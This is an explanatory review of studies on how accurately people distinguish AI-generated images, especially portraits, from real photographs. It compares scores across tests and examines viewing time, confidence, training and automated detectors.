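*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports the largest test, with 50,444 participants and 749,828 judgments. The team made more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept 450 that didn't look generated at first glance, and mixed them with 149 photographs. Participants were right about five times out of six, according to Kellogg Insight.

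Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, reported an even higher average of 85.2%. Their 1,664 participants, aged 20 to 69, each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026, and at least half got 18 or more right.

| Test | People who judged images | Generated pictures | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | 663 | GAN faces from before 2023 | 46.6% |
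| *Characterizing Photorealism* | 50,444 | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | about 83% |
| *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* | over 12,500 | Generated or altered pictures in Microsoft's quiz | 62% |
| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney v7 | 54% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 2,203 | StyleGAN2 faces | 49% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 85% |

### Why the scores differ so much

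Three of these tests took their real faces from the Flickr collection that Nvidia used to train StyleGAN. People scored 46.6% and 49% in the two tests that used GAN-generated faces, and 85% in the third, which used faces from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both years newer than the GANs.

The likely reason is that a GAN trained on the Flickr portraits learns to reproduce their lighting, framing and camera quality along with the faces. The newer tools were not built to imitate that one collection, and their portraits seem to have a recognisable look. In Kim and Kim's test, phone users who said they relied on texture scored 4.0 points higher than those who didn't, and those who said they relied on a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher, after adjusting for age, sex and the other cues they used. Images from an older generator can therefore be harder to identify as fake than images from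 a newer one, if the real pictures in the test are the kind the older generator learned from.

How researchers select the generated pictures also matters. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues threw out faces with visible flaws, and Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The *Characterizing Photorealism* team found that human selection had a significant effect on accuracy. But people still did well on that team's pictures, which had also been filtered, so filtering alone doesn't bring scores down to chance. Some of those pictures also showed full figures or groups, where more can go wrong.

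Close-ups may also be hard because people take in a face as a whole and so overlook small faults in it. Cooke and colleagues suggest this to explain why people in their study did worse on faces than on landscapes, where they got 54.7% right.

Four in five of Kim and Kim's participants used phones, and phone users scored 3.65 points lower than people on computers, so phone use can't explain the high average. Age made a bigger difference. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 points per year of age, or about 18 points between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old. On computers, it fell by about 7 points over the same 30 years. A test with mostly young participants may therefore overstate how well the public would do. But the Waterloo team found no significant difference between age groups, and the students in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' test, who were 19.6 years old on average, did no better than chance.

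### Comparing the 85% with the 54%

Kim and Kim's test and Pavão's both ran online, showed each person 20 pictures one at a time, and used generators that were current in 2025.

The two studies used different mixes of pictures, but this explains little of the gap between their results. Kim and Kim drew from a pool of 70 photographs, 70 ChatGPT-4o portraits and 70 Imagen 3 portraits. If they sampled it evenly, two-thirds of the pictures were generated, and someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Reaching 85% would still take a sensitivity (d′) of almost 2.0, even for someone who knew the mix and favoured "AI" by the best amount. An unbiased person would need 2.1. Pavão's participants recognised 51.8% of the generated pictures and 55.8% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of only 0.19.

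The pictures probably explain much more. Pavão used the captions of real web photographs of men and women as prompts, so the generated pictures showed similar scenes, poses and clothes. Kim and Kim also generated counterparts to real portraits, but they compared the distinctive output of two tools with Flickr snapshots. Their participants first judged four practice portraits and learned the answers, which may have taught some of them what the generated ones looked like.

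Inexperience with AI probably doesn't explain the low score. Pavão recruited mainly through social media and personal and professional contacts, and thought the participants probably knew more about AI than most people.

Neither score is a general measure of how well people could spot generated portraits in 2025. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would have to show both sets of pictures to the same people.

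### Whether accuracy has fallen

The scores in the table can't show a trend, because the tests differed in nearly every way. Das's work for the research organisation Epoch AI is more useful because it directly compares older and newer generators. The scores were 71% for early Midjourney models and 54% for models released since 2025.

As Das words them, these figures are hit rates, meaning the share of generated images that people correctly called generated. A hit rate of 54% amounts to guessing only if people also mistake about 54% of real photographs for generated ones. If they made that mistake only as often as the Waterloo participants did (31.5%), their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 1.04 to 0.58. That would be a large drop, but to about the same sensitivity as the Waterloo participants had.

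If Das chose the old and new images in the same way, this is good evidence that images from newer generators are harder to detect. It doesn't support Pocol's guess that accuracy was much lower by 2025 than in the Waterloo survey. Participants in that survey recognised 52.6% of the generated pictures, which came from 2022, so 54% would not be a decline. Early Midjourney images may have been easier to recognise than the ones the Waterloo team picked.

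The survey company Conjointly ran tests in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. In the last round, 301 American adults judged six photographs and six pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that accuracy "stayed low" while the generators improved. With so few pictures, though, the choice of which to include could easily hide a change in accuracy or make one appear.

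Viewers may also be learning from experience. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, people who came across AI more often were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25). Cooke and colleagues, who used older material, found no such benefit. Across their images, sound and video, people who called themselves highly familiar with deepfakes got 51.9% right, compared with 51.1% for people who were unfamiliar with them.

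### Viewing time

An experiment supports Pocol's claim that people scrolling past a picture miss the telltale details. The *Characterizing Photorealism* team randomized how long each picture stayed on screen, so differences in accuracy couldn't come from careful people choosing to look for longer. Display time had a significant effect on accuracy.

Pavão saw a similar pattern, with quick answers close to chance and slower ones more accurate. Pavão's participants chose their own pace, however, so those who took longer may just have been more careful or more skilled.

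The low scores of Bray and colleagues' unhurried participants suggested in 2022 that more time doesn't help much with some pictures. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues made students look at each face for at least three seconds before answering, and the students still scored 49%. Since people who take their time also do badly on GAN faces without obvious flaws, browsing speed may have only slightly lowered the scores of Cooke and colleagues' participants on faces.

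### Confidence

Researchers in Australia tested Pocol's claim that people overrate their skill. They showed 125 people a series of faces, after removing generated ones with obvious flaws. According to ANU Reporter, the 89 people with ordinary face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance. The other 36, "super-recognisers" who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, had only a slim advantage. Participants were consistently confident, even when their scores didn't justify it.

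A poll in the United States had similar results. The Nation (2026) reports that most Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify generated images and videos. When tested, 80% of those aged 18 to 34 identified AI images only half the time. The test included only two generated headshots, so it measures each person's ability only roughly.

Kim and Kim found that more confident people did better at the task, with a correlation between confidence and performance of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. This is consistent with the Australian result, because confident people can outscore hesitant ones even if both groups overestimate how well they will do.

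Amy Dawel of the Australian National University, one of the researchers, told ANU Reporter that many people are confident they can spot AI-generated faces because they have used tools like ChatGPT and DALL-E, whose pictures are less realistic than the best generated faces. If so, their confidence may be reasonable for the ChatGPT portraits in Kim and Kim's test but badly misplaced for a carefully chosen GAN face.

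### Training

The same press release suggested that people can't easily learn to spot AI faces. A few months later, a team including Dawel and James Dunn, another of the Australian researchers, published a training method that worked well.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, drew people's attention to six qualities of the whole face instead of asking them to look for flaws. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* lists these qualities as distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Accuracy in spotting the AI face almost doubled, according to Scientific American (2026).

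Dawel's explanation in PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) is that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and that untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. This could account for the size of the improvement. If people already notice these qualities but misinterpret them, correcting that mistake should help far more than giving them another list of flaws to look for.

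The result counts against Pocol's forecast that people might struggle however well trained they are, but only for faces from one generator. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) identifies it as StyleGAN3, a GAN from 2021. Dawel told PetaPixel that the team still had to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces. It may not work on portraits from ChatGPT or Midjourney, which could differ from real faces in other ways.

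*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), an earlier experiment with StyleGAN3 faces, also found that a short training session helped. Without training, people with ordinary face-recognition ability caught 31% of the generated faces and super-recognisers caught 41%, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). Meike Ramon, who reviewed the study before publication, pointed out in Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* that the researchers didn't test people again later, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The trained and untrained groups were also made up of different people, so it is hard to say how much any one person improved.

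Training can also help people trust real photographs. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, 32 intelligence analysts judged pictures before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real pictures. If half the pictures were real, accuracy on generated ones rose by only about 4 points. In Bray and colleagues' test, by contrast, advice lowered accuracy on real pictures. Some of the analysts' improvement may have come from practice, and they were a small and unusual group.

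### Detection software

Pocol recommended software because people do badly, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues compared people with software. On StyleGAN2 faces, one program got 97% right and another 79%. Students rated each of 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. They recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the generated ones. They called nearly the same share of real and generated faces generated, so they could barely tell them apart.

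On video, by contrast, people did better than the programs. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips, half of them deepfakes, and got 63% right, while two programs scored 49% and 39%. The better program caught 83% of the fakes but also labeled 86% of the genuine clips as fake.

For the faces, the researchers had picked programs that earlier work had shown to be good at finding the traces GANs leave. For the videos, they used programs that hadn't been trained on clips from that collection, and the clips involved several kinds of manipulation. The results therefore don't mean that software is good at stills and bad at video. It seems to do well when the fakes resemble those it learned from, and can fail badly when they don't.

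Tests on newer pictures fit this explanation. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) evaluated 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images, with pictures from 291 generators. The best detector averaged 75.0% and the worst 37.5%. Their ranking changed between image collections, and detectors with the same design performed very differently depending on their training data. *Characterizing Photorealism* cites earlier work in which cropping and compression, both common on social media, left some detectors barely better than guessing.

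The best detector averaged 75%, higher than people scored on Pavão's pictures and lower than they scored on Kim and Kim's. Nobody ran that detector on either set, so it's unclear whether it would have done better than people did.
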